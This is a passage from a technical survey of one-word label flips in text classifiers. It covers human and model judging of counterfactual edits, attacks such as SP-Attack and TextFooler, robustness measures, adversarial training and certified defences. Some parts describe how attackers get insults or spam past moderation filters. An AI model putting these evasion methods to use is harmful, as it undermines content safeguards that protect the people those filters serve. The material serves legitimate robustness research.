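In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied this second use. Five language models wrote edited texts with FIZLE and a related prompting method, FLARE. The researchers selected 45 texts for each model and dataset, and at least two of 90 participants labeled each edit. Participants saw a new label in only 42% to 73% of the SST-2 edits, depending on the model and method. On AG's News, the range was 62% to 87%.

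Wang and colleagues also used 15 classifiers and language models to judge the labels. For the edits that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with FIZLE, the table shows the share that each judge counted as flipped. In SNLI, the third dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Judge | SST-2 | AG's News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 80% | 100% |
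| BERT, trained on each task | 85% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the edits | 86% | 60% | 56% |
| Phi4-14B, an unrelated model | 86% | 61% | 65% |

(The paper lists only the differences between people and models. The table reads them as the people's rate minus the model's, since the opposite reading would put some rates above 100%.)

On SST-2, many edits flipped the models' labels but not the readers'. If BERT were the classifier being explained, this would happen for at least 23% of the edits. On AG's News, by contrast, BERT kept its old label for many texts that readers assigned to a new topic. The SNLI result is harder to trust because readers reported a new label for every edit in all ten combinations of model and method, even though they agreed with each other only moderately across the study. The procedure may have pushed them towards a new answer.

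The language models that wrote the edits could be poor judges of them. Llama 3 70B classified 86% of its own FIZLE edits on SST-2 as flipped, while people saw a flip in 42%. Unrelated models that had not been trained on the dataset matched people most often, but even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Models that were more accurate on ordinary texts weren't better judges. A classifier may do well on ordinary reviews by relying on a few sentiment words, and an edit that changes only those words will mislead it. Two judges can also have the same overall flip rate while disagreeing about individual texts, so even a close match would not prove that a model can replace human readers.

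Attack researchers now use language models as judges too, with a similar risk. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the MR texts edited by five hard-label attacks on BERT. It gave the original label to 66.2% of the texts edited by LBA and 61% to 66% of those edited by the other four attacks, compared with 91.5% of the unedited texts. But GPT-4o can make mistakes, so some of the edited texts it labeled differently may have been valid attacks that fooled both models.

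### What an attacker has to preserve

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) defend attack research in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that an edit doesn't have to go unnoticed in a security setting. Someone who wants to get an insult past a moderation filter can write clumsily, as long as the target still recognises the insult. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared document. The people who download it know it has been altered, but they accept the changes if the content survives.

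Other attackers also need their text to seem natural to readers. A student who disguises a plagiarised essay has to preserve both the argument and the grammar, because a teacher will read it. Phishing emails and fake news must also seem genuine. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected a computer of altering 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Many of these edits would therefore make a scam less convincing.

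In all these cases, the harmful content still has to reach a reader. If an edit turns an insult into a compliment, the message gets past the filter but the attacker gains nothing. So the reply is a good argument against requiring every substitution to preserve the exact meaning, but not against checking the true label.

The raw flip rate is the right measure only when the attacker does not care how people read the text. If a program screens job applications and nobody reads them, an applicant can use any wording that produces the desired label, including nonsense. Spammers can do the same with hidden words, although the visible part of the message still has to make sense.

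## What does a one-word flip reveal about the classifier?

A one-word flip shows that the classifier gives different labels to two texts that differ by one word, and anyone with access to the classifier can confirm this by submitting both. This is true whether the flip came from an attack, an explanation program, or someone trying words at random, and even if the edit failed as an attack because it changed the meaning. A broader conclusion, such as that the classifier is biased against sequels, requires more evidence, which researchers have mostly gathered by collecting many flips.

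### How often is one word enough?

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, ran three attacks against BERT that may change several words, and counted how many of the successful edits had changed only one:

| Attack | AG's News: flip rate | AG's News: share of flips with one changed word | MR: flip rate | MR: share of flips with one changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
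| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

The shares probably understate how often a one-word flip exists, because greedy attacks can change several words where a different single swap would have worked. The same words also recurred across edits. For example, inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news.

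### Measuring every word

Xu and colleagues therefore measured what each word in the vocabulary can do. Let D⁺ be the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and V the vocabulary. To test a word w on a text, put w in place of each word of the text in turn. If at least one of these edits gives a wrong label, w can flip the text. The word's *single-word flip capability* is

κ(w) = (number of texts in D⁺ that w can flip) / |D⁺|

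The classifier's *robustness against single-word perturbation*, ρ, is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text. The table works this out for the film classifier, with three texts and a vocabulary of four words:

| Text | Score | dreadful | sequel | splendid | excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long film with a superb cast | 1.2 | flip | flip | flip | – |
| A long superb film with an excellent cast | 2.7 | flip | flip | – | – |
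| A long film with a dreadful cast | −2.3 | – | – | – | flip |
| **κ** | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Six of the twelve pairs flip, so ρ is 0.5. The general relation between the two measures follows from counting the pairs by column. A word w flips κ(w) · |D⁺| texts, so the whole vocabulary produces |D⁺| · Σκ(w) flipping pairs. Dividing by the total number of pairs, |D⁺| · |V|, gives the share that flip, which is the average of κ. Therefore

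ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) · Σκ(w)

Testing every one-word edit is slow with a real vocabulary. Xu and colleagues used about 20,000 words, so a 43-word news item has 860,000 one-word edits. Testing them all took 720 seconds per item, and 197 hours on one graphics processor for the whole news sample.

Their faster algorithm, EUBA, masks each position of the text in turn and runs the network forwards and backwards once. If g is the gradient at the mask, the estimated log-probability of the correct label y after putting w there is

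log P(y | masked text) + g · (e_w − e_mask)

This is the same kind of estimate as HotFlip's, but it starts from the mask instead of the original word. EUBA tests the most promising substitutions first and stops after a set number of failures in a row, usually 512. It then tries words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label, each at its most promising position. It can miss flips but never counts false ones, so its estimate of ρ is never too low. For BERT, it estimated ρ at 91.5% on AG's News and 86.4% on MR, compared with 90.9% and 83.8% from the exhaustive tests.

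A ρ of 90.9% still leaves 9.1% of the 20,000 words, or about 1,800, that could each flip the label of an average news item alone. For an average film review, the number is about 3,200. In the whole vocabulary, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items, and at least 12.4% of the reviews.

Xu and colleagues report that the strongest 0.1% of words can flip up to 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. Chandler (2025) writes in the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* that 0.1% of the vocabulary accounts for almost half of all flips in some applications. That doesn't follow from Xu and colleagues' result, because thousands of weaker words can flip the same texts. Even if the top 0.1% could flip every text, they would make up only about 1% of the flipping pairs on AG's News (0.1/9.1) and about 0.6% on MR.

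### One-word attacks

A few strong words are still enough for an effective attack. SP-Attack, also by Xu and colleagues, takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them at every position in a text until it has 50 edits that flip the label or runs out. It then returns the edit with the best combination of high sentence similarity and low perplexity. The table shows flip rates against BERT, counting only edits with a similarity above 0.8:

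| Dataset | SP-Attack (one word) | CLARE, one-word edits only | CLARE, any number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 82.7% | 32.6% | 84.4% |
| MR | 93.5% | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 57.6% | 87.5% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 49.0% | 83.6% |

Changing one well-chosen word worked about as well as changing several. Human judges agreed that SP-Attack's edits kept the original label for 87% of the news items and 93% of the MR reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. Multiplying SP-Attack's percentages by its flip rates gives corrected rates of about 72% and 87%. These rates are rough because the judges saw only texts that all three attacks in the comparison had flipped. They also saw the label and said whether they agreed with it, which may have encouraged them to agree.

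SP-Attack needs gradients to find its 50 words, so an outsider could not normally compile the list. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who calculates the list and leaks it. Anyone who had it could then attack MR reviews with about 470 queries per review, while CLARE needs 1,460.

### What ρ counts

The definition of κ does not include meaning, similarity or fluency, so a perfect classifier would not reach a ρ of 100%. In the film example, it would change its label when "dreadful" replaced "superb", and when "excellent" or "splendid" replaced "dreadful". At least three of the twelve pairs would flip, so its ρ could be at most 75%.

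Some mistakes raise ρ. The film classifier misses the change from "dreadful" to "splendid", and this counts as robustness. A program that labelled every text positive would score 100%, because its label would never flip. So the lower ρ on MR than on AG's News is weak evidence that the sentiment classifier is worse, especially since one word can legitimately reverse a review much more often than it can turn a sports story into a business story.

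A high κ doesn't always mean the classifier reacts strongly to the new word, either. Replacing "superb" with "the" leaves the film sentence with a score of −0.4, so the flip counts towards the κ of "the" even though it comes entirely from losing "superb". Cases like this may explain why almost every word can flip a few per cent of the texts. Some texts probably depend so heavily on one word that replacing it with nearly any other changes the label.

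The estimate of ρ also depends on which texts are used. Xu and colleagues define ρ on training texts, which the classifier has already seen. For BERT on MR, their estimate falls from 86.4% on training sentences to 77.2% on test sentences. After retraining with their defence, SP-Defense, the gap is wider, with estimates of 99.8% and 83.1%.

ρ measures how hard it is to change a classifier's label by swapping one arbitrary word, so it is useful for comparing two classifiers of similar accuracy on the same texts. Someone still has to read the flips to find out how many are mistakes.

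### Words that override the rest

The words with the highest κ are easier to interpret than the average. On AG's News, seven of the top ten were about technology, and "Linux" alone could flip 49% of the texts. Xu and colleagues argue that a sports or business story doesn't become technology news because one word changes to "Linux", so the classifier has probably learned a superficial association. On MR, the top ten were mostly negative words such as "never", which often should change the label.

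Xu and colleagues then removed these words from training texts that already contained them. This barely affected accuracy on AG's News, and on MR, accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. The classifier could usually label those texts correctly from the remaining words, even though putting the same word into other texts often changed their labels.

CLOSS's edits to film reviews fit this pattern. In one, "worst" overrode the rest of a favourable Columbo review. Pope and Fern suggest from such flips that the classifier may react to one or two sentiment words and ignore most of the text. However, CLOSS looks for the most effective substitutions, so its successes can't show how much the rest of the review counts when no such word is present. Some flips also seemed to need two words together. When "Excellent documentary" became "Very pathetic", neither change appeared to work without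 the other.

The size of an edit can also be a clue to whether a label is wrong. Replacing "good" with "decent" corrected RoBERTa's label for the review about "some good movies". BERT correctly labelled the same review negative, and flipping its label took two changes, from "dying to see" to "loving to see" and from "does not have highs and lows" to "does not lack highs and lows". Pope and Fern observed that wrong labels often needed little change to correct, which would make sense if many mistakes lie close to the decision boundary.

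On QNLI, CLOSS could often make the classifier reject a passage by changing a word that the passage and question shared, as in the question about Luther's last sermon. Adding a shared word sometimes had the opposite effect. One question was about who the ESPN Deportes commentators were for Super Bowl 50, and the passage covered only the channel's agreement to broadcast the game. When CLOSS changed "commentators" to "agreements", the classifier labeled the passage as answering the question, although the new question makes no sense. Reliance on shared words would explain both kinds of flip, so together they are stronger evidence for it than either would be alone.

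### From single flips to rules

A flip is more informative if the same substitution changes the label in many texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for such substitutions and treated them as bug reports. Their program paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, and keeps the paraphrases that change the classifier's label. It then generalises these edits into replacement rules, and selects rules that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, cause many mistakes and don't duplicate one another.

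They applied the method to a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. The flip rates below are shares of the sentences that it had labelled correctly:

| Rule | Flip rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is → was | 4% | "Ray Charles is legendary" becomes negative |
| movie → film | 2% | "the movie pretty much sucked" becomes positive |
| film → movie | 1% | "Excellent film" becomes negative |
| this → that | 1% | "Now this is a movie I really dislike" becomes positive |

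The two middle rules support each other. In the examples, "film" pushes the label towards positive and "movie" pushes it towards negative, so the classifier seems to treat "film" as the more favourable word. A single flipped review would not be enough evidence for this.

People struggled to find such rules themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the program's rules caused three to four times as many mistakes as rules written by human experts. The experts were still useful for checking whether the program's rules preserved meaning. On average, they accepted 17.3 of 20 sentiment rules, but only 8.7 of 20 rules for a system that answers questions about pictures.

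Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, looked for rules that work on many classifiers at once. They trained 63 of them, including several related to BERT, and chose six that together represented the others well. For every training text, they tried each permitted synonym of each word and measured how far the six classifiers' average score for the correct label fell and how far the scores for other labels rose. Averaging the total over all texts with the same label gives the strength of a rule. To attack a new text, a program applies the strongest matching rules without sending any queries. Yuan and colleagues allowed it to change up to 30% of the words, and averaged the results over all 63 classifiers:

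| Source of the edits | AG's News flip rate | MR flip rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six classifiers | 69.0% | 87.7% | 0 |
| Rules from word counts in the training data | 39.6% | 79.0% | 0 |
| PWWS, attacking each classifier directly | 69.1% | 92.0% | 176 and 98 |

Yuan and colleagues built the rules in the middle row without a classifier, using only how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data. On MR, these rules worked nearly as well as the others, so many flips there seem to come from the data rather than from a peculiarity of one network. In a news story about tax cuts, changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" fooled all 63 classifiers.

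One rule for negative reviews replaces "excellent" with "splendid". The association scores suggest that "splendid" appeared only in positive training reviews, while "excellent" appeared in both kinds, so the rarer word is the stronger sign of praise. The invented film classifier has the opposite bias. Another rule, which replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", also appears in the dictionary that Enhos and colleagues built from attacks on a different dataset. They say the rule does not work in reverse because words like "brainy" are rare.

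A one-word flip doesn't always expose a mistake. Replacing "average" with "mediocre" makes a review less favourable, and a classifier should take some account of that. Most flips also don't fool other classifiers. When Yuan and colleagues used the PWWS word substitution attack against one classifier on AG's News, only 40% to 45% of the successful edits fooled another classifier of the same general kind. A single flip on one classifier is therefore poor evidence of a bias in the training data.

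### What a single flip leaves open

An average news item has some 1,800 one-word flips, so anyone who presents one as the explanation has chosen it from many. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect and says it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, to show. In the film sentence, for example, changing "superb" to "dreadful" suggests that the classifier responds sensibly to praise and blame, while changing "film" to "sequel" suggests an odd bias.

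Even a correct flip can lead a reader to the wrong reason. Someone who learns that "splendid" would have made the label negative may conclude that the classifier treats it as a negative word. Its weight is in fact +0.3. A substitution removes one word and adds another, and here the removal does all the work:

| Edit | Effect of removing the old word | Effect of adding the new word | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
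| superb → splendid | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| film → sequel | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

A developer can separate the effect of removing the old word from the effect of adding the new one by also submitting the text with the old word deleted. Without "superb", the score is already −0.4, so removing that word is enough to cause the flip. Without "film", the score is still 1.1, so adding "sequel" must cause that flip. The separation is less exact in a neural network, because deleting a word also changes how the network processes the others.

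The test would not explain why the classifier has these weights. That requires looking at the training data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they found that changing "color" to "colour" altered 2.2% of the picture system's answers. They suspected that most of the people who wrote the training questions were American.

Retraining can also make an explanation out of date. Several different classifiers can often fit the same data almost equally well, and the smallest edit that flips one may not flip another. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found that counterfactuals chosen to lie close to real data worked more reliably across models, but required larger changes for any single model. The smallest edit is still a good answer to a question about this particular classifier, but it is a less reliable guide to what a retrained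 version would do.

Unnatural edits reveal little about how the classifier handles ordinary reviews. "Thisecrated" flipped a glowing review, but no reviewer will write it. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish bugs that ordinary users will run into from inputs that only an attacker would produce. The nonsense word matters to an operator worried about attacks, but for a developer trying to improve accuracy on normal text, "movie" → "film" matters much more.

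### Importance scores can change while the label doesn't

Small word changes can also rearrange lists of important words, even though these lists cover the whole text instead of one possible edit. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, an attack that works much like TextFooler with the goal reversed. It ranks words by how much hiding each one disturbs the importance scores. Then it replaces them with synonyms that change the scores as much as possible, and rejects any edit that changes the label.

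Ivankay and colleagues tested three ways of scoring word importance, two based on gradients and one on attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word. They measured the correlation between the scores before and after the edits, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Changing the end of one film review from "excitement and milla power" to "arousal and milla wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18, while the classifier stayed equally confident in the same label. Three changes to a news item about a military base in Romania reduced it to −0.07. The attack lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did on all five datasets and all six kinds of network.

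Some of the edits are doubtful as synonyms. In the news item, for example, "clinton" replaced "rumsfeld". Sentence similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but that is a loose standard, since even random substitutions often score above 0.8. More importantly, a new explanation may be correct. A classifier can give two similar texts the same label for different reasons, and accurate explanations should then differ. Ivankay and colleagues take the changes in the explanations as a sign that they are unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the classifier decides. To establish that, they would also have to show that the classifier processed both texts the same way.

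How much an explanation appears to change also depends on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME's explanations of a DistilBERT classifier. In one example, a patient describes heartburn and stomach pain. Changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" left "heartburn" at the top of LIME's word list but reordered the words below it. The similarity between the two lists ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

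The choice of similarity measure could decide the outcome of an experiment. Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity of the lists below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a measure based on Kendall's tau, which compares the lists position by position, gave a success rate of 100% on both datasets. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list gave 7% and 8%. LIME relies on random samples, so its lists vary somewhat even when the text stays the same, and under the strictest measures this variation counts as a successful attack. Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counts as a completely different explanation. This correction matters less for the results of Ivankay and colleagues, because they compared scores by position in the text, not by word.

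*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) goes further by guaranteeing a minimum for how often an explanation includes words that an attacker has changed. It explains classifiers that base their decision on many versions of a text, each with most of the words randomly removed. By default, it uses 10,000 versions of each text, with 80% of the words dropped. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words and strengthens if the explanation may list more words.

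Flips can also help test importance scores. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses label flips from a TextFooler-style attack to examine whether explanations are faithful. In the film sentence, for example, replacing "superb" with "splendid" changes the label because the word's weight drops from 1.6 to 0.3. An importance list that gave both words the same score would not explain the flip.

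## What does the overlap mean for making classifiers robust?

A robust classifier must keep its label when an edit leaves the true label unchanged, such as replacing "superb" with "splendid", and change its label when an edit changes the true label, such as replacing "superb" with "laughable". Attack programs and explanation programs both search for edits that flip the classifier's label, so their results bear mainly on the first requirement. Neither returns edits that change the true label but leave the classifier's label the same.

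A developer who counts only flips can easily make a classifier worse. Labelling every text positive would prevent all flips, and raising the film classifier's bias from 0 to 1 goes part of the way:

| Text | True label | Score with bias 0 | Score with bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long film with a superb cast | positive | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| A long film with a splendid cast | positive | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| A long sequel with a superb cast | positive | −0.1 | 0.9 |
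| A long film with a laughable cast | negative | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A slow film with a laughable cast | negative | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The higher bias stops the attacks with "splendid" and "sequel", but the classifier now gives a positive label to the slow film with the laughable cast, which it used to label correctly. Adjusting individual word weights works better. Raising "splendid" above 0.4 and "sequel" above −1.1, and lowering "laughable" below 0.4, corrects every mistake in the table. The two requirements are therefore compatible. Whether a defence meets both depends on which edited texts it uses and which labels it gives them.

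### Training on edited texts

In *adversarial training*, the developer runs an attack on the training texts, gives the edited texts their original labels, and trains the classifier on both the original and edited texts. The new classifier has weaknesses of its own, so the developer usually repeats the attack during training.

The method relies on the original labels still being right for the edited texts. In logistic regression, a training step on a text labelled positive raises the weight of each word in the text in proportion to 1 − P(positive). For "A long film with a splendid cast", 1 − P(positive) is 0.52, and the step correctly raises the weight of "splendid". If the attack instead substitutes "dreadful" and the text keeps its positive label, 1 − P(positive) is 0.91, and the step raises the weight of "dreadful" by 1.7 times as much. A wrongly labelled edit therefore changes the weights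 more than a correctly labelled one, because the classifier gives its label a lower probability.

SP-Defense, which Xu and colleagues designed against their own one-word attack, avoids a full search and edits training texts in three quicker ways:

- Random augmentation replaces a random word with another random word from the vocabulary.
- Gradient-based augmentation makes the one-word swap that should lower the correct label's probability most, estimated from a single gradient.
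- Special word augmentation puts in a word that is much more common in texts with some other label, at a random position.

Half of each training batch gets gradient-based edits. For the other half, the program chooses at random between original texts and the other two kinds of edit.

Xu and colleagues write about augmenting an example, meaning a text and its label, which implies that the edited text keeps the original label. They describe no check on whether the new word changes the meaning. This is mostly harmless for topic classification, since one word rarely changes a story's topic, but it is riskier for sentiment. In the film sentence, the gradient-based method would choose "dreadful", which lowers the score more than any other word, and training on the edited sentence would teach the classifier that it is still positive.

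Averaged over four datasets, SP-Defense raised ρ, the share of text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text, by 14.6 for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT. It lowered SP-Attack's flip rate by 30.4 and 21.2. All four figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the attack's average flip rate against BERT fell by about a third, from 87.6% to 57.2%. The table gives BERT's results before and after the defence:

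| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | ρ on training texts | ρ on test texts | SP-Attack flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 93.7% → 94.3% | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% | 82.7% → 33.7% |
| MR | 87.7% → 87.5% | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 80.6% → 79.3% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% → 93.7% | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% |

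The defence worked best on news topics, where keeping the original label is safest. It failed completely in one of the eight cases, SP-Attack against DistilBERT on MR, where the flip rate was 73.2% before the defence and 73.4% after. The defence also gave some protection against TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, whose flip rates fell in 20 of 24 tests.

The ρ of 99.8% on MR is suspiciously high. It means only about 0.2% of the vocabulary could flip the classifier's prediction on an average training review, although the estimate can miss some flips. More words than that should be able to turn a positive one-sentence review into a negative one. The classifier has probably learned to ignore some real changes of meaning, at least in sentences it saw during training. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would not reveal this, because such sets contain few pairs of reviews that differ by one decisive word.

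### Proving that no substitution works

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because it covers only the edits that the attack happened to make. If ten words in a text have five synonyms each, the text has 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible versions, counting the original. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median number of permitted versions of an IMDb review is 10³¹, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. A proof of robustness has to cover all of a text's permitted versions without checking each one.

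For a linear classifier, it is enough to add up the lowest weight available at each position. Jia and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks with *interval bound propagation*. For each position, the program takes the embeddings of all the permitted words and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then works out the lowest and highest possible output of every unit in the next layer, and so on up to the label's score. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the lowest output is

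lowest = b + Σ (positive weight × lowest input) + Σ (negative weight × highest input)

If the correct label still wins in the worst case at the last layer, no permitted combination of substitutions can flip the text.

These bounds are safe but can be loose. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, "superb" is (2, 0), "splendid" is (0, 2), and the next unit adds the coordinates. Both words give 2. But the program has recorded only that each coordinate lies between 0 and 2, so its bounds on the sum are 0 and 4. If the text is classified as positive whenever the sum exceeds 1, neither word can flip the label, but the program can't prove this. The bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

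Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to be easy to certify. Their training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss over all permitted substitutions. They also added a layer that rearranges the embeddings so that similar words fit into a smaller box. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of development reviews. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb test reviews:

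| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Minimising the upper bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that no permitted substitution can flip lies between the figures in the two columns. The attack figure may be too high because an attack can miss a substitution that works, and the certified figure may be too low because a loose bound can fail to prove that a review is safe. For the last network, the two figures are almost equal. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

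Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues found that the network reached only 86% accuracy even on its training data, and making it larger didn't help. They suggest that training against so many substitutions adds a lot of noise.

Interval bounds also scale badly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which introduces a later certification method called CISS, reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the network's depth.

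### Voting over random substitutions

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, found a way to certify BERT without analysing its layers. Their program makes many copies of a text, replacing each word at random with one from a set of related words. BERT labels each copy, and the program outputs the most common label. Averaging over random changes like this is called *randomized smoothing*. The certificate applies to the most common label, not to BERT's label for the original text.

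The proof depends on how much the sets of related words overlap. Suppose "superb" and "splendid" have sets of the same size that share 90% of their words. Then 90% of the random copies of the sentence with "superb" could equally be copies of the sentence with "splendid". Changing the word can therefore move any label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. If an attacker changes several words with overlaps q₁, q₂, … , the largest possible shift is

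Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · …

In the worst case, the winning label loses Q and the runner-up gains Q. The vote is safe if

winner's share − runner-up's share − 2Q > 0

Suppose the classifier labels 80% of the copies positive and 20% negative. If the attacker can change two words, each with an overlap of 0.9, Q is 0.19 and the left side is 0.22, so the label is safe. With five such words, Q is 0.41 and the left side is −0.22, so the method can't certify the label. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares. The program estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so each certificate has a small, chosen risk of error, such as 1%.

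At first sight, the formula makes long reviews hopeless. It works because many overlaps equal 1. Ye and colleagues group words that a chain of synonyms connects. If a group has fewer than K words, every word in it gets the whole group as its set, and swapping one for another can't change the vote at all. In a larger group, each word gets its K nearest neighbours within the group. Raising K increases the overlaps but brings in less closely related words, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDb show:

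| K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Chains of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked words through their own lists of neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *CISS* criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated words in this way, and reports a case in which SAFER gained some robustness only when its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

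Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDb reviews for BERT with K set to 100. TextFooler had cut undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The method certified a much smaller share of Amazon reviews, 24.9% with a convolutional network, but interval bounds certified only 14.0%.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing from substitution to reordering, inserting and deleting words. It uses a different kind of randomness for each operation. For substitution, it chooses close synonyms more often than distant ones, and for deletion, it blanks out words at random. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on three datasets with BERT and an older recurrent network. Insertion and deletion make the second requirement harder to meet, because a label that stays the same when any single word is inserted or deleted also stays the same when that word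 is "not".

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, work with the slope and curvature of the network's output. If M bounds the slope for each input coordinate and T bounds the curvature for each pair of coordinates, then moving the embeddings by δ changes an output by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Training adds penalties for large values of M and T, so the network learns to respond more smoothly to changes in its input.

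Bouri and colleagues say the curvature term gives tighter guarantees than an earlier method that used only M. But they define M as a limit on the slope at every permitted input. If all the points between the two embeddings are also permitted, the first sum alone limits the change, and adding the second can only loosen the guarantee. The curvature penalty may still help as a training method, but the evidence for that would have to come from the experiments.

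The main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo questions with ten topics, 23.4 percentage points above the earlier method. Despite its name, this figure doesn't prove robustness, because it is the accuracy measured after a particle swarm attack. It also covers only texts that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after standard training. It therefore labelled about 57% of all texts correctly both before and after the attack (0.633 × 0.907).

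The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. Every other method is less accurate under attack than on ordinary texts, as expected if those figures cover all texts. On Yahoo, S-GBT's accuracy under attack is more than 20 points higher than its ordinary accuracy. If the other figures cover all texts, the earlier method's 67.3% is better than S-GBT's 57%. S-GBT looks stronger on IMDb, at least for the recurrent network, which kept an ordinary accuracy of 88.4% and, under three attacks, still correctly classified 85.6% to 92.4% of the reviews it had initially got right.

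### A proof about a list of words

A certificate covers only the substitutions in its synonym list, which may leave out a word that an attacker would use, such as "splendid" or "sequel". Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume the developer knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

The list may also include a word that changes the true label. Suppose a faulty list gives "excellent" and "laughable" as substitutes for "superb". The lowest possible score for the film sentence is then −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, so the classifier is certified as robust on that sentence. The certificate then proves that the classifier will label a film with a "laughable" cast as positive. Errors like this in the list are likely in practice, because Chiang and Lee found that most neighbours in a synonym embedding are not synonyms in the right sense.

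Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDb reviews in their own test and 79.7% in Ye and colleagues' test, which used a different substitution list. *CISS* certified 76.45% on IMDb, 7.2 points more than the next best method in its own comparison, although Ye and colleagues had already reported 87.35%.

### When robustness causes missed changes

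Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in images of handwritten digits. They took a network proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another, and asked 40 people to label the results. On 100 images edited by a program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the original label it guaranteed was no longer right for many of these images.

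A program changed a limited number of pixels in images of digits. On the images where people then saw a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 80% of the time, while five networks built to resist attacks agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the trade-off to the measure of distance. A distance is *aligned* with the true labels if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different one. The invented distances from "superb" used earlier show what happens with and without alignment:

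| New word | True label changes? | Distance in a synonym embedding | Distance in an ordinary embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| splendid | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| sequel (for "film") | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dreadful | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 |

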